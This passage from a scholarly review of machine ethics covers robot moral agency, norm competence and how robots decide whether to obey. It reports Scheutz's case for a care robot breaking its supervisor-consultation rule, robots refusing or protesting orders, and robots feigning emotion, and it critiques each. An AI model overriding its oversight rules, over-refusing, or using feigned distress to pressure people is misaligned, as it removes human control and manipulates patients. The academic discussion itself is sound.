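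Floridi and Sanders replace the human criteria for moral agency with less demanding ones. Coeckelbergh keeps the human ideal of a free, rational and self-conscious agent with moral imagination, but asks only whether a robot appears to meet it. An email filter can therefore be a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders but not for him. In 2009 he thought that neither existing robots nor pets passed his test. Until a robot passes, he wants people to blame its users and designers, who must then show that they were not responsible.

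A year later Coeckelbergh applied the same idea to emotions:

1. Morality depends on emotions, which help people to notice what matters in a situation.
2. Robots have no emotions by the usual standards, because they lack consciousness, mental states and feelings. It isn't even clear how anyone could establish that a robot had them.
3. Engineers could therefore at most build robots that follow moral rules without emotion. Such a robot would resemble a psychopath and would be dangerous.
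4. However, people cannot inspect each other's feelings either, and in practice they rely on how others appear.
5. A robot that learned to appear to have emotions could therefore take part in moral life, at least as a "quasi-moral" robot.

The third step is plausible for robots with a fixed list of rules. A medicine robot must respect a patient's refusals and also protect the patient's health. When these duties conflict, the robot needs some way to choose between them, and a rule that always ranks one above the other will be wrong for some patients.

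The comparison with psychopaths creates a problem for the last step, though, because some psychopaths are charming, and appearing to have feelings they lack makes them more dangerous. If a medicine robot waits three hours to report that a patient refused her heart tablet, sounding worried about her does not make her safer, and it may lead her family to trust the robot more than they should.

The danger remains unless whatever makes the robot appear emotional also affects what it does. Behdadi and Munthe mention a version of Coeckelbergh's idea that meets this condition, in which engineers build artificial remorse, guilt and pride into how a robot learns. A nurse's complaint might then make the robot apologize and also make it less likely to wait next time. But that change in behavior would protect the patient even if the robot never looked sorry.

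The comparison with courts also has a problem. Judges have only outward signs, but they use them as evidence of what the defendant intended. If someone finds a diary in which a remorseful defendant planned the whole crime, the court concludes that it was wrong about him. Coeckelbergh himself says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, and it is hard to see what they could be adequate to except what really happened. He could reply that the diary is just another appearance, and that the best judgement fits all the appearances together. But then a robot's program and records are appearances too, and an engineer who has studied them may no longer see a moral agent.

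Virtual responsibility would justify only virtual punishment, in which the robot need only appear to suffer. This might seem to close Danaher's retribution gap, since a grieving family could watch the punishment without anyone being hurt. Coeckelbergh recognizes this advantage but does not favour the idea, because he doubts that satisfying a desire for revenge is a benefit and thinks such displays would make society less humane.

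### Treating a robot as if it had a mind

Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, argues that people should apply the same criteria for moral agency to robots as to humans. We judge whether people are moral agents by how they behave and by the reasons they give, which show whether they understood the situation. Johansson would hold a robot responsible if it did well enough in a moral Turing test. She supports this with two imaginary cases: someone transfers a human mind into a computer, and aliens turn out to be robots. If we had worked with such an alien for years, finding circuits inside it would seem a poor reason to stop expecting it to keep its promises.

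Despite the article's title, this "as if" proposal need not be functionalist, because it leaves open whether moral agency also requires consciousness. If it does, a robot might not be a moral agent even if it is reasonable to treat it as one.

If scientists discovered a reliable test for consciousness and the robot failed it, the two views would lead to different conclusions. The result would make no difference to a functionalist, but someone who thought that consciousness mattered, and had treated the robot as conscious only for lack of better evidence, would have to reconsider. Behdadi and Munthe also mention Ryan Tonkens's bolder claim that machines that show the usual signs of consciousness really are conscious, so that on his view scientists would have nothing left to discover with such a test.

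Aliens who talked about guilt before they had ever met a human would be a more convincing case than any present robot, because their talk would be good evidence that they had something like guilt. A robot's talk of guilt is weaker evidence if its language model learned it from people. We can apply the same criteria to both and still draw different conclusions from the same words, because we also consider how humans came to say what they say. For example, we find an apology less convincing if we learn that the person's lawyer wrote it.

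Behdadi and Munthe also argue, on grounds of caution, that people should risk treating something as a moral agent when it isn't one rather than risk excluding a real moral agent. This argument is familiar in the case of moral patients, since an animal may suffer if people wrongly assume that it can't. It is weaker for moral agents, because mistakenly blaming a robot can also do harm. The care home may escape criticism, and the next patient may have to rely on the same badly designed robot.

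### Deciding whom to include

David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, objects to the usual practice of finding out what something is before deciding how to treat it. Philosophers do not agree on what consciousness is, and nobody can observe it directly in others. Gunkel also points out that choosing which property should count is already a moral decision, made by those who are already included. He is mostly concerned with whether people can wrong robots, but the criticism also applies to agency. Being responsible partly means answering for something, and a community has to decide whom it will demand or accept an answer from. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, similarly criticizes detached reasoning about properties and emphasizes that ethics depends on relationships, history and language.

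Gunkel is right that choosing which property counts is a moral decision, but that does not make properties a bad basis for granting status. People do not blame toddlers for breaking things, because toddlers do not understand what they have done, and this rule protects them. Past exclusions were often unjust because the claims behind them were false. Men who denied women the vote on the grounds that women lacked reason were wrong, and pointing this out was a good way to argue against them.

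Behdadi and Munthe also want to change the question, but for more practical reasons. They suspect that the two camps are talking past each other, and they think the debate does little to help anyone who has to decide what to do with a machine. They propose asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as blaming and sharing responsibility. People could discuss this without using the term "moral agent".

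On a hospital ward, this would split one large question into several smaller ones. The staff might ask the medicine robot why it waited, because the answer could help them prevent another missed dose. They might not want it to apologize to the family, who could find this insulting. They might also refuse to let it share the blame with a nurse, in case that made her less careful. Behdadi and Munthe suggest considering the value of the machine's task, the harm the machine might do to others, and the wider social effects of including it. They compare very advanced machines that develop through learning to children, whom adults treat as more responsible as they grow up.

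People can agree that moral agency is a status we grant and still disagree about whether to grant it to robots. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks societies decide the moral status of AI rather than discover it, because people construct both their machines and their ethical systems. But she thinks it unlikely that any coherent ethics would make it right to give AI the status of a moral agent or patient, and concludes that people should not build AI to which they would have obligations.

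Behdadi and Munthe themselves worry most about what they call the demarcation problem. Any criterion that excludes machines may also exclude some people who should be included, and any criterion that includes all the right people may also include machines that there is no similar reason to include. Suppose the staff blame only those who can explain their decisions. A robot with a language model might qualify, while a nurse who has lost her speech after a stroke might not. If they require guilt instead, they exclude the robot but also a colleague who never feels guilty about anything. Requiring membership of the human species would include newborn babies. Behdadi and Munthe say they don't know how serious the problem is.

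This problem seems most serious if people have to be either fully inside or fully outside the moral community, but existing practices are more flexible. Staff may not blame a man with severe dementia for hitting a nurse, but they may thank him for helping to lay the table. They can have reasons to include him that don't depend on his current abilities, such as his past and his family ties. A robot could explain itself better than he can and still have none of these other claims to inclusion. In *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, Behdadi (2023) extends the practical approach by considering animals alongside AI, again asking what people should do.

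### Blame as a way to improve conduct

One purpose of blame is to make people behave better in future. If blame could also make robots behave better, people might have a reason to hold robots responsible even if robots do not deserve to suffer.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, argues that philosophers should pay more attention to how people hold others responsible. He builds on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which explains responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and on later work by David Shoemaker. In Shoemaker's account, people who hold someone responsible may be responding to the character an act expresses, the judgement behind it, or the regard it shows for others. Tigard thinks a machine with one of these features could be responsible in that respect. For example, a medicine robot might have to answer for its judgement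 that a tablet could wait, even if it has no regard for the patient.

Tigard relies less than Coeckelbergh on how a machine appears and more on human attitudes and interactions. He treats sanctions as one way to influence a machine's behaviour and compares them to fines for companies, which people impose without expecting the company to feel anything. He admits that this kind of responsibility falls short of the kind people ascribe to each other. He also notes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

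Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, claims that people's responsibility practices in practice require only the capacity to behave reliably as a community's moral rules demand. On this view, a robot with this capacity would be morally responsible in the same sense as most people and belong to the moral community. Gogoshin distinguishes such responsibility from moral autonomy, which includes acting for moral reasons, and neither expects robots to have moral autonomy nor thinks they should.

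The argument depends on how blame works. For example, someone might promise to help a friend move house but stay in a bar to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents him for it. Gogoshin points out that an adult already knew that breaking the promise was wrong, so the resentment makes him feel bad rather than teaching him why it was wrong. The bad feeling gives him a different reason to keep his promises, and the habit may remain after the feeling has gone. In this way people condition, or even "program", each other to follow moral rules, but they can't observe whether someone has also begun to act for the right reasons.

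This account seems to describe some blame very well, particularly blame directed at children and careless colleagues. But people also change their reactions when they learn about someone's reasons. If the friend missed the move because he was taking a neighbour to hospital, the resentment normally disappears, although he still broke his promise. If he helped only so that he could look through the private letters of the person moving, that person has good reason to resent him, even though he kept his promise. People often misjudge each other's reasons, but this doesn't mean that their practices concern only behaviour.

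Gogoshin responds to a similar worry by arguing that a general regard for others isn't enough for morality, since someone may lie out of kindness. This is true, but it doesn't show that motives are irrelevant to blame.

Another difficulty is that robots do not need the kind of conditioning that Gogoshin describes. Humans learn to follow rules partly because disapproval hurts, whereas engineers can program a robot to follow them. A robot could therefore have the capacity that blame is supposed to develop in people, yet be unaffected by blame. If it then broke a rule, it would make sense to repair it rather than blame it. Blame would be useful only if the robot could learn from complaints, as the medicine robot might if engineers designed it to.

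Usefulness is not enough to make blame appropriate. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether people should hold infants and people with grave intellectual disabilities responsible whenever this would have good social effects. Most of us would say no, even if scolding a confused patient made her quieter. A supporter of useful blame could answer that this practice would be cruel and so do more harm than good. But that objection doesn't apply to robots that feel nothing. On this reasoning, blaming a robot would be easier to justify the less it could suffer, which is roughly the opposite of what Sparrow thinks.

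### Confucian roles for robots

Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues have looked to Confucian ethics for a different way to design morally competent robots. In Confucian role ethics, people have duties as parents, children, friends or rulers, and become better people by learning to fulfil these roles well. A designer following this approach would ask what role a robot has in relation to a particular person and what someone who fills that role well would do. A good friend, for example, sometimes points out a friend's faults to help her improve. Zhu, Williams and colleagues therefore think that a robot may sometimes need to rebuke the people it works with. Researchers have run experiments on how people react to such rebukes.

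A robot's role is a clearer guide to how it should behave than whether it is conscious. If the medicine robot is the nurse's assistant, it should tell the nurse when a patient refuses a tablet. But if the care home presents it to the patient as a companion, the patient may expect it to keep what she says private. The care home should settle this conflict before it buys the robot, and it can do so without deciding whether the robot is conscious.

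But a role can define a robot's duties without making the robot responsible for what it does, and Confucian ethics itself requires more than performing duties. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that people think they honour their parents by feeding them, though people also feed dogs and horses, and without reverence he sees no difference. A robot may be able to perform every duty of a good companion yet lack the reverence that Confucius thought made such service valuable. The role-based approach is therefore more useful for deciding how robots should behave than for deciding whether they are moral agents.

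### When appearances and practices go wrong

If a robot's status depends on how it appears, the company that designs it has much control over that status. Suppose a company sells the same medicine program in two bodies, one with a sad face and an apologetic voice and one a plain white box. Both wait three hours to act after a patient refuses a heart tablet. It would be strange if only the robot with the face were responsible. The company would also have a reason to choose the face, since a family angry with the robot may be less angry with its maker.

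Gogoshin raises a related problem for John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", the view that people should give a robot moral status if it behaves like beings that already have it. Someone could build a machine that imitates pain to lure a kind person into a trap. The machine's behaviour might justify going to help, at least until the trap became obvious. But if behaviour were all that mattered, it would be hard to explain why the victim was deceived about the pain.

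A widespread practice can also be a mistake. Courts in medieval Europe sometimes tried and executed pigs for killing children. The trials may have comforted the families, and everyone in the courtroom may have taken them seriously. We still think the courts were wrong, presumably because a pig cannot understand a law or a charge. Nyholm et al. worry about similar absurdities with social robots, which take the place of a partner in human relationships but fail to do what morality requires of a partner. They think people may have to choose between changing their idea of responsibility to accommodate robots and limiting the roles robots can have.

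The pigs also show why it is difficult to discuss practices without returning to properties. In *When is any agent a moral agent?*, Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby define moral agency in terms of when people can appropriately hold an agent responsible. To explain "appropriately", they then set out conditions that the agent must meet. Behdadi and Munthe face the same difficulty, because deciding whether staff should complain to a robot requires knowing whether it can understand the complaint or change in response.

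Still, changing the question changes which properties matter. If the staff complain to the robot to prevent another missed dose, they need only check whether it acts differently afterwards, not whether it is conscious. If it doesn't change, they should complain to the manufacturer instead. But the practical approach has not avoided the older debate when it comes to whether the robot deserves blame. Many people think that blame is fair only if the wrongdoer deserves it, and Behdadi and Munthe accept that setting this view aside requires a moral argument.

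## The parts of moral competence in social robots

People need more capacities in moral life than understanding a complaint and acting differently afterwards. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, Malle and Scheutz (2014) try to list all these capacities and ask how engineers could build them into robots. They claim that any social robot must have moral competence. They base their list on what ordinary people expect of each other, without defining "true" moral competence, and treat whether a robot is a moral agent as a separate question.

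### Why a helpful robot would need it

In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) points out that norms apply in every part of human life, from etiquette to the law. People will expect robots that live among them to respect these norms, and a robot that doesn't may cause harm.

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up while a cat is sitting on it. The frightened cat jumps off and sprains an ankle. He also describes a warehouse robot that stops suddenly because a worker is close by, and the worker runs into it. Both robots have safety features, but these fail in situations the designers did not consider. The robots also cannot learn from the harm, because they do not register it. Scheutz concludes that robots will go on harming people. Because he thinks a ban on autonomous robots is unrealistic,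 he sees moral competence as the only way to minimize the harm.

The examples don't fully support this conclusion. A weight sensor would protect the cat, and moral norms would not help a robot that didn't know sudden movements frighten cats. Scheutz could rightly reply that sensors will never cover every surprise, but robots often fail in such cases because they lack ordinary knowledge of their surroundings. The case for moral competence is stronger when a robot knows how its options would affect people and still has to choose, as the medicine robot does after a refusal.

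Malle and Scheutz also allow for partial competence, so their claim is narrower than it sounds. For example, a robot that watches for crimes might judge what it sees without having to decide how to respond.

### The five elements

The list of the parts of moral competence had four items in 2014. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), Malle and Scheutz expanded it to five by separating moral vocabulary from norms.

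| Element | What goes in | What comes out | Example for the medicine robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Cues about the place, the time, people's roles and what they are doing | The norms that apply, and which matter most | At night it speaks quietly |
| Moral vocabulary | Words and the events they describe | Moral concepts connected with each other | It distinguishes "forgot" from "refused" |
| Moral cognition and affect | Someone's behaviour and the norms that apply to it | A judgement that the behaviour was wrong, and of how much blame it deserves | It judges that a nurse who ignored a refusal did worse than one who never heard of it |
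| Moral decision and action | Goals, options, their likely effects, and norms | An action that the robot can still revise | It calls a nurse instead of waiting |
| Moral communication | A judgement or decision, and the listener's role | Criticism, an explanation or an apology | It tells the nurse why it called |

A robot with a system of norms would have to know which norms apply where, learn new ones, and rank them differently as circumstances change. Human norms also range from concrete rules, such as not eating with one's fingers, to broader principles, such as being polite to the elderly, and the values those principles serve, such as respect. In 2015 Malle and Scheutz thought that existing AI could handle such a system in a limited setting, such as the care of elderly people at home.

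They proposed a structured set of keywords for moral vocabulary, covering norms and the qualities of people, violations and those who commit them, and responses to violations, such as blaming, forgiving and making excuses. Language models have since made this the easiest element to supply, because they use all these words fluently. But a robot also has to connect the words with events, and one that can define "neglect" may still fail to notice that a patient has had nothing to drink.

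Moral cognition starts with noticing that someone has broken a norm. Judging how much to blame them takes more information, including whether they caused the outcome, what they intended and what they could have done instead. In one of Malle and Scheutz's examples, Sharon leaves a shop with a T-shirt she hasn't paid for. About 75 per cent of people assume she did this intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears, since she had a reason to take it. If they learn instead that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, it looks like an accident. A robot would have to start from the same assumption as people and revise it in the same direction.

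Malle and Scheutz do not think that moral judgement requires emotion. They find no compelling evidence that it does, and people can make moral judgements without much emotion. Rodogno would disagree, because he thinks that a judge without emotions does not fully grasp what "wrong" means. But the way a robot expresses a judgement may still upset people, for example if it calmly remarks that a man who hit a child in the face deserves a significant amount of blame. Malle and Scheutz therefore think that robots may need to match the intensity of their words to the seriousness of the act.

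On their account, a moral decision is like any other reasoned choice, except that norms guide and limit it. The robot represents its goals and options, looks for relevant information, weighs values and probabilities, and chooses an action. It must be able to learn from blame, but it does not need the freedom that Johnson requires, because most people seem to use "free will" to mean only the ability to choose and act without much hindrance.

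Some writers add that a moral decision-maker must feel the pain of others. Malle and Scheutz reply that someone can feel another person's pain and still act badly. They think people will accept that a robot cares if it attends to someone, helps her and gives her needs priority. This gives engineers a goal, but a robot that appears to care can mislead people, as can Coeckelbergh's robots that appear to have emotions.

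Moral competence includes communication because morality also regulates what other people do. Robots would have to explain their own actions and criticize those of others, and the right explanation depends on whether they acted intentionally. If the medicine robot wakes a patient at night to give her a tablet, it should give a reason, such as that the tablet could not wait. If it wakes her by bumping into the bed, it should name the cause and what could have prevented it. To tell whether it acted intentionally, the robot has to compare what it did with what it had planned. Criticizing people is harder. Malle and Scheutz expect people to regard robots as low in status, so a robot may have to withhold some criticism unless someone's safety is at stake.

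### When people would treat such a robot as a moral agent

Malle and Scheutz predicted in 2015 that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they perceive it to have norms and at least one of the other four elements. They mean that people will ascribe some rights and obligations to the robot and blame it for what it does. Norms are necessary because judgements, decisions and conversations are moral only if they draw on norms. The prediction could come true even if the robot lacked the elements people perceived in it.

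The prediction seems too broad. A program that removes abusive posts from a website has rules and identifies violations of them, but few of its users would say that it has rights or obligations. Malle and Scheutz could answer that users don't perceive the program as having norms, because it applies the same rules everywhere and never learns new ones. The hypothesis would then depend mostly on an explanation of what makes people see norms in a machine, and it would predict less than it first appears to.

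They also mention a study in which toddlers at a childcare centre came to treat a robot as a peer after a few months. They describe the robot only as reasonably autonomous and do not say that it had norms. Perhaps familiarity can produce some of the effects that the hypothesis attributes to moral competence.

*Learning How to Behave*, a later account by Malle and Scheutz, divides the five elements into two constituents (norms and vocabulary) and three activities (judgement, action and communication). All three activities depend on norms, but vocabulary is needed mainly for communication. Malle and Scheutz describe the moral competence of current robots as "at best rudimentary".

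### How a robot can store a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody demands it of others.

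A robot cannot carry one short list of norms from place to place. When the researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene. Malle and colleagues therefore store each norm as a relation between an action *A* and a context *C*:

𝔻(*A*, *C*) = *d*, where *d* lies between 0 and 1

The number *d* measures how strongly the community demands the action. A value of 0 means the action is prohibited, 0.5 that it is optional, and 1 that it is required. An interval around *d* shows how uncertain the estimate is, which they connect with how widely people follow the norm. They prefer this to the more obvious form "if *C*, then *A* is required", which causes problems in reasoning about duties. In standard logic, such a conditional is true whenever *C* is false, so a rule about a situation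 that never arises would be correct whatever it required.

One norm for the medicine robot might look like this, with invented numbers:

- *C*: a dose is due, the patient has refused it, and her record says that this medicine cannot wait
- *A*: call a nurse within five minutes
- 𝔻(*A*, *C*) = 0.95, with an interval from 0.90 to 1

Because the norm is a prescription, it gives the robot a goal, and *d* determines the goal's priority. A prohibition would stop the robot from pursuing a goal in a forbidden way, and a permission would let the robot keep a goal it already has.

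If the patient asks the robot to tell nobody, the robot will violate a norm whatever it does, because reporting a refusal against a patient's wishes has a *d* of 0.2. Malle and colleagues want it to minimize the seriousness of its violations. A simple measure of seriousness is the distance between *d* and 0.5. Failing to call would then score 0.45 and breaking the confidence 0.30, so the robot calls. If the patient had refused a vitamin pill, *d* for calling a nurse might be only 0.6. Failing to call would then score 0.10, so the robot would keep her secret.

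The result depends on the robot recognizing its context. It might gather cues, such as the room, the time and the roles of the people present, until it can identify the context and activate all the norms that belong to it. Alternatively, single features might activate norms directly. A sleeping patient, for example, would activate the norm of being quiet without the robot having to classify the whole situation. Nobody knows exactly how people do this. In 2019, Malle and colleagues thought artificial agents could not yet recognize the relations that define many contexts, such as who is doing what in which role. They suggested limiting a robot to a place with few contexts, such as a nursing home.

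A robot can also compare a new situation with ones it has stored. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) describes a kitchen robot that is about to bring someone a knife from behind. The robot compares this plan with three stored scenes. A man with a baseball bat who creeps up on someone and hits them scores 0.4465 for similarity, a surprise delivery of flowers scores 0.4285, and a cook who warns people as he passes behind them with a hot saucepan scores 0.2910. The closest match is a moral violation, so the robot changes its plan to speak before it approaches. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

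The robot reaches a sensible decision, but only narrowly. If the flowers had scored 0.02 higher, the procedure would have approved the original plan, and the robot would have silently approached someone from behind while holding a knife. Structural similarity is a poor guide when the only difference that matters is the object the robot is holding.

A deeper problem with the definition of a norm is that it refers only to what people do and demand. Malle and colleagues want a robot to estimate *d* from how consistently people follow a norm, how strongly they urge it on each other and how severely they react to violations. On a ward where the staff routinely hide tablets in food and scold newcomers who don't, the robot would learn that it ought to hide tablets. Semler expects a moral agent to distinguish moral rules from mere conventions, but on this definition honesty and queuing might differ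 only in how strongly people demand them. The levels in the system of norms could help, since hiding tablets conflicts with the value of honesty, but the robot would have to rank honesty above what everyone around it demands, despite having learned its rankings from them.

### Why Scheutz wants explicit ethical agents

In Moor's terms, a robot with built-in safety features is an implicit ethical agent, and a robot that reasons with stored norms is an explicit one. Scheutz argues for explicit agents by considering how an engineer might fix a robot that follows the rule "in situation *S*, do *A*", where *A* is sometimes wrong. She can add a list of forbidden actions, but then the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. If she also forbids inaction and tells the robot to choose the best permitted action, it will get stuck when every option is forbidden. It could then choose the option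 most useful for its task, but that may not be the one that does the least harm.

She could also add moral costs to the robot's calculation of usefulness. But the robot might then call for help and wait instead of carrying a badly wounded person to hospital, because carrying someone uses a lot of energy. Scheutz thinks no amount of energy should count against a life here, although energy is a good consideration in other situations. How much the ordinary costs should count depends on the moral importance of the situation, which the robot still has no way to assess.

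Scheutz's main example is a care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any medicine. The patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down. It must either break the rule or let her suffer needlessly. Human carers would consider how bad the pain was and whether they could justify breaking the rule afterwards. Scheutz wants robots to represent obligations, norms and values explicitly so that they can reason similarly.

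The example also shows why someone would write such a rule. The robot knows that the drug is harmless only because the example assumes it. Real robots make mistakes, and the supervisor is there to catch them. A robot that could set the rule aside whenever it was confident would be most dangerous when it was wrong. The care provider could also have foreseen a lost connection and authorized one dose in advance.

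Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) therefore prefer implicit agents where possible, because engineers can evaluate these agents' moral choices during development and give assurances about how the agents will behave. They accept explicit agents only for settings that are unpredictable or too complex. Scheutz would say that homes and hospitals are such settings, so the disagreement may be mostly about how far designers can simplify the robot's work. An implicit agent is enough for a solution like Danielson's, in which the robot refers every refusal to a nurse, but a person who lives alone with a robot may not have a nurse available.

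Scheutz admits that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of. He thinks engineers should start anyway, because companies won't wait for psychologists and philosophers to agree before they sell robots.

### Whether competence is more than a list

Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, agrees that robots need moral competence but objects to treating it as a set of parts that engineers can add or leave out. He prefers the psychologist Georg Lind's definition of moral competence as the ability to resolve conflicts on the basis of moral principles, by thinking and discussion instead of violence and deceit. In Lind's theory, this ability is inseparable from a person's moral orientation, meaning the principles they prefer to act on. These range from avoiding injury to oneself, through respect for the law, to universal principles of justice.

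Orientation seems to matter. One medicine robot might call a nurse because the patient needs her tablet, and another because unreported refusals lead to complaints against the manufacturer. Both could have all five elements, and on most days they would do the same thing, but they would act differently if a patient had no relatives who might complain.

The difference from Malle and Scheutz is smaller than it looks, though, because Schmiljun notes that Lind's orientation is close to their system of norms. Their framework could include orientation if the robot's highest values explained why it followed its other norms. The elements can also exist separately. Malle and Scheutz point out that young children can detect many violations of norms but have difficulty applying the norms to their own plans. It is less clear whether a robot with only some of the elements would be useful. For example,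 nurses would soon lose respect for a robot that scolded them for talking at night while its own motor woke the patients.

Schmiljun (2018) had objected in *Robot Morality* that the components of moral competence are inconsistent and that they depend on our ordinary idea of a person, which leads back to the question of whether machines could be people. Malle and Scheutz hoped to avoid that question by discussing one capacity at a time.

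### How a robot decides whether to obey

A morally competent robot would sometimes refuse an order. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. In the table, a visitor tells the medicine robot to give a patient a second sleeping tablet.

| Condition | Question for the robot | A possible ground for refusal |
|---|---|---|
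| Knowledge | Does it know how to do this? | It has never learned to open this bottle |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | Its gripper is broken |
| Priority and timing | Can it do this now? | It has to finish the evening round |
| Social role | Does its role oblige it to do this? | It takes such orders only from nurses |
| Permissibility | Would this violate a norm? | A second tablet could harm the patient |

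Few people would object to a robot that refuses an order it cannot carry out. Refusals based on role or permissibility are more controversial. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) defend them in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* by imagining robots that never refuse on these grounds. One robot follows a stranger down the street because he told it to. Another tears a plank off the neighbour's fence because a builder asked for one more.

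Briggs and Scheutz express the last two conditions in a single rule, in which α is the robot and φ is what someone wants it to do:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot adopts an action φ as a goal if it is obligated to do φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. A supervisor's order normally creates an obligation, although only an administrator can give certain orders. The robot is permitted to leave φ undone if φ is unsafe, and φ is unsafe if it might harm anyone, including the robot.

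In a demonstration of the system, a Nao robot stood at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, and it refused, giving this as the reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored the belief that there was no support, so its rules classified the action as unsafe and it refused on that ground. After the person promised to catch it, the robot obeyed the next order to walk.

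Briggs and Scheutz present this as a proof of concept. The robot accepted the person's promise to catch it without checking whether the person was close enough to do so. A visitor might overcome the medicine robot's objection just as easily by claiming that the doctor had approved a second tablet. The safety rule is also too broad for a hospital. Almost any medicine might harm someone, so a robot that applied the rule as written would hardly ever hand out a tablet. It would have to weigh how likely and serious the harm was against the harm of leaving the patient untreated.

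### Protests, questions and rebukes

Refusing keeps the robot from doing harm itself, but the person who gave the order may still carry it out without the robot. Briggs and Scheutz tested whether a robot's protest can change people's minds. Participants watched a Nao robot finish building a red tower of drinks cans, then told it to knock down towers of various colours. It knocked down the other towers when asked, but protested when they chose the red one. If they insisted, it eventually showed signs of distress, and it gave in after three repeated requests.

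Briggs and colleagues report that nearly all participants who had not saved the red tower for last responded to the robot's protest by choosing another tower. Those who came back to the red tower usually tried again, but roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot would have given in. The researchers found the effect repeatedly, including when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot did not look human, and when it protested in writing.

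A hidden operator controlled the robots, so the experiments tested people's reactions and not a robot's moral reasoning. The stakes were also tiny. People may have spared the tower because they felt sorry for the robot or guessed the experimenters wanted them to, without thinking that knocking it down was wrong. An unjustified protest might work just as well. If the medicine robot showed distress whenever a patient refused a tablet, some patients would probably take tablets they had a right to refuse.

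A robot can influence people without protesting. Suppose a visitor tells the medicine robot to read out a patient's records, and it asks whether he wants this year's or last year's. The question suggests that the request is acceptable. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments by Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams as preliminary evidence that such questions can change how permissible people think a norm violation is. A robot that asks for clarification when it should refuse may weaken the norm for the person who made the request and for bystanders.

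If the effect is real, the order in which a robot checks the conditions for obeying a command matters. In Briggs and Scheutz's list, permissibility comes last. A robot that stops at the first failed condition might tell the visitor that it doesn't know how to open the records, which implies that it would read them out if it could. It would be better to check first whether any interpretation of the request is permissible, and to ask for details or mention practical obstacles only if one is.

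The wording of a refusal matters too. Briggs and colleagues use the idea of face threat, which comes from research on politeness. A remark threatens someone's face if it damages the approval or freedom of action that she wants from others. They expected people to prefer refusals whose face threat matches the seriousness of the request, and tested this with 60 Americans recruited online, two of whom they excluded for failing an attention check.

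The remaining 58 participants watched videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two people to play the board game Battleship. One player leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. The robot responds with a mild question, such as whether the player is sure she should be asking this, or with a rebuke that she shouldn't ask and that it is wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response, and the researchers varied the order.

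| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | Appropriate | Too harsh, and the robot became clearly less likeable |
| Looking in the wallet | Not harsh enough, on weaker evidence | Appropriate |

Harshness ratings matched the prediction. Likeability ratings matched it only in part, because participants liked the robot only a little less when it was too mild about the wallet. Briggs and colleagues suggest that an uncertain robot should perhaps err on the side of mildness if likeability is the concern. The robot's response did not affect how permissible participants thought the request was. The researchers suspect this is because even the mild question, unlike a request for clarification, did not suggest that the robot might eventually comply.

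This was a small study in which participants watched videos and were not rebuked themselves. It therefore cannot show whether rebukes make people behave better, which is presumably why Zhu, Williams and colleagues want robots to deliver them. Seeing all four versions may also have made participants more sensitive to the differences between them. Likeability is a doubtful goal for a robot that has to defend a norm. A manufacturer that wanted its robots to be popular would make all their rebukes mild, even when an owner had asked a robot to go through someone's wallet.

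Briggs and colleagues think a robot should work out how much blame a request deserves before it chooses its words. It should consider whether the person knew the request was wrong, and whether the robot's standing allows it to say so. If a worried daughter asks the medicine robot to hide a tablet in her mother's yoghurt, the robot could say "It would be wrong for me to do that", which blames her less than "You should not have asked".

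They warn against leaving such choices to a language model alone. In 2021 they said that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, combined pieces of text without regard for accuracy or morality. Later models are much better at judging tone, as participants' high ratings of GPT-4's moral evaluations suggest, so this part of the warning is out of date. Their other reason still applies. They want a robot to justify a refusal by citing the principle that led to it, and they think this requires an explicit record of its principles. The daughter could then find out whether the robot's principles forbid deceiving her mother or only crushing that particular tablet. If the problem is only the crushing, she might solve it by asking for a liquid.

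## How robots have been made to choose between right and wrong

According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, Colin Allen and others first sorted the methods for making machines choose between right and wrong in 2005, into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. A top-down designer chooses a moral theory or a set of principles and writes a program that works out what they require in each situation. A bottom-up designer gives a learning program many examples and lets it find the pattern in them. A hybrid design has a fixed framework of values, but the machine learns how to apply them.

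### From moral arithmetic to learning by example

Jeremy, a program that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen created and described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), is almost purely top-down. It follows Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure overall, after subtracting displeasure. The user estimates how each action would affect each person, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers and adds up the results for everyone affected.

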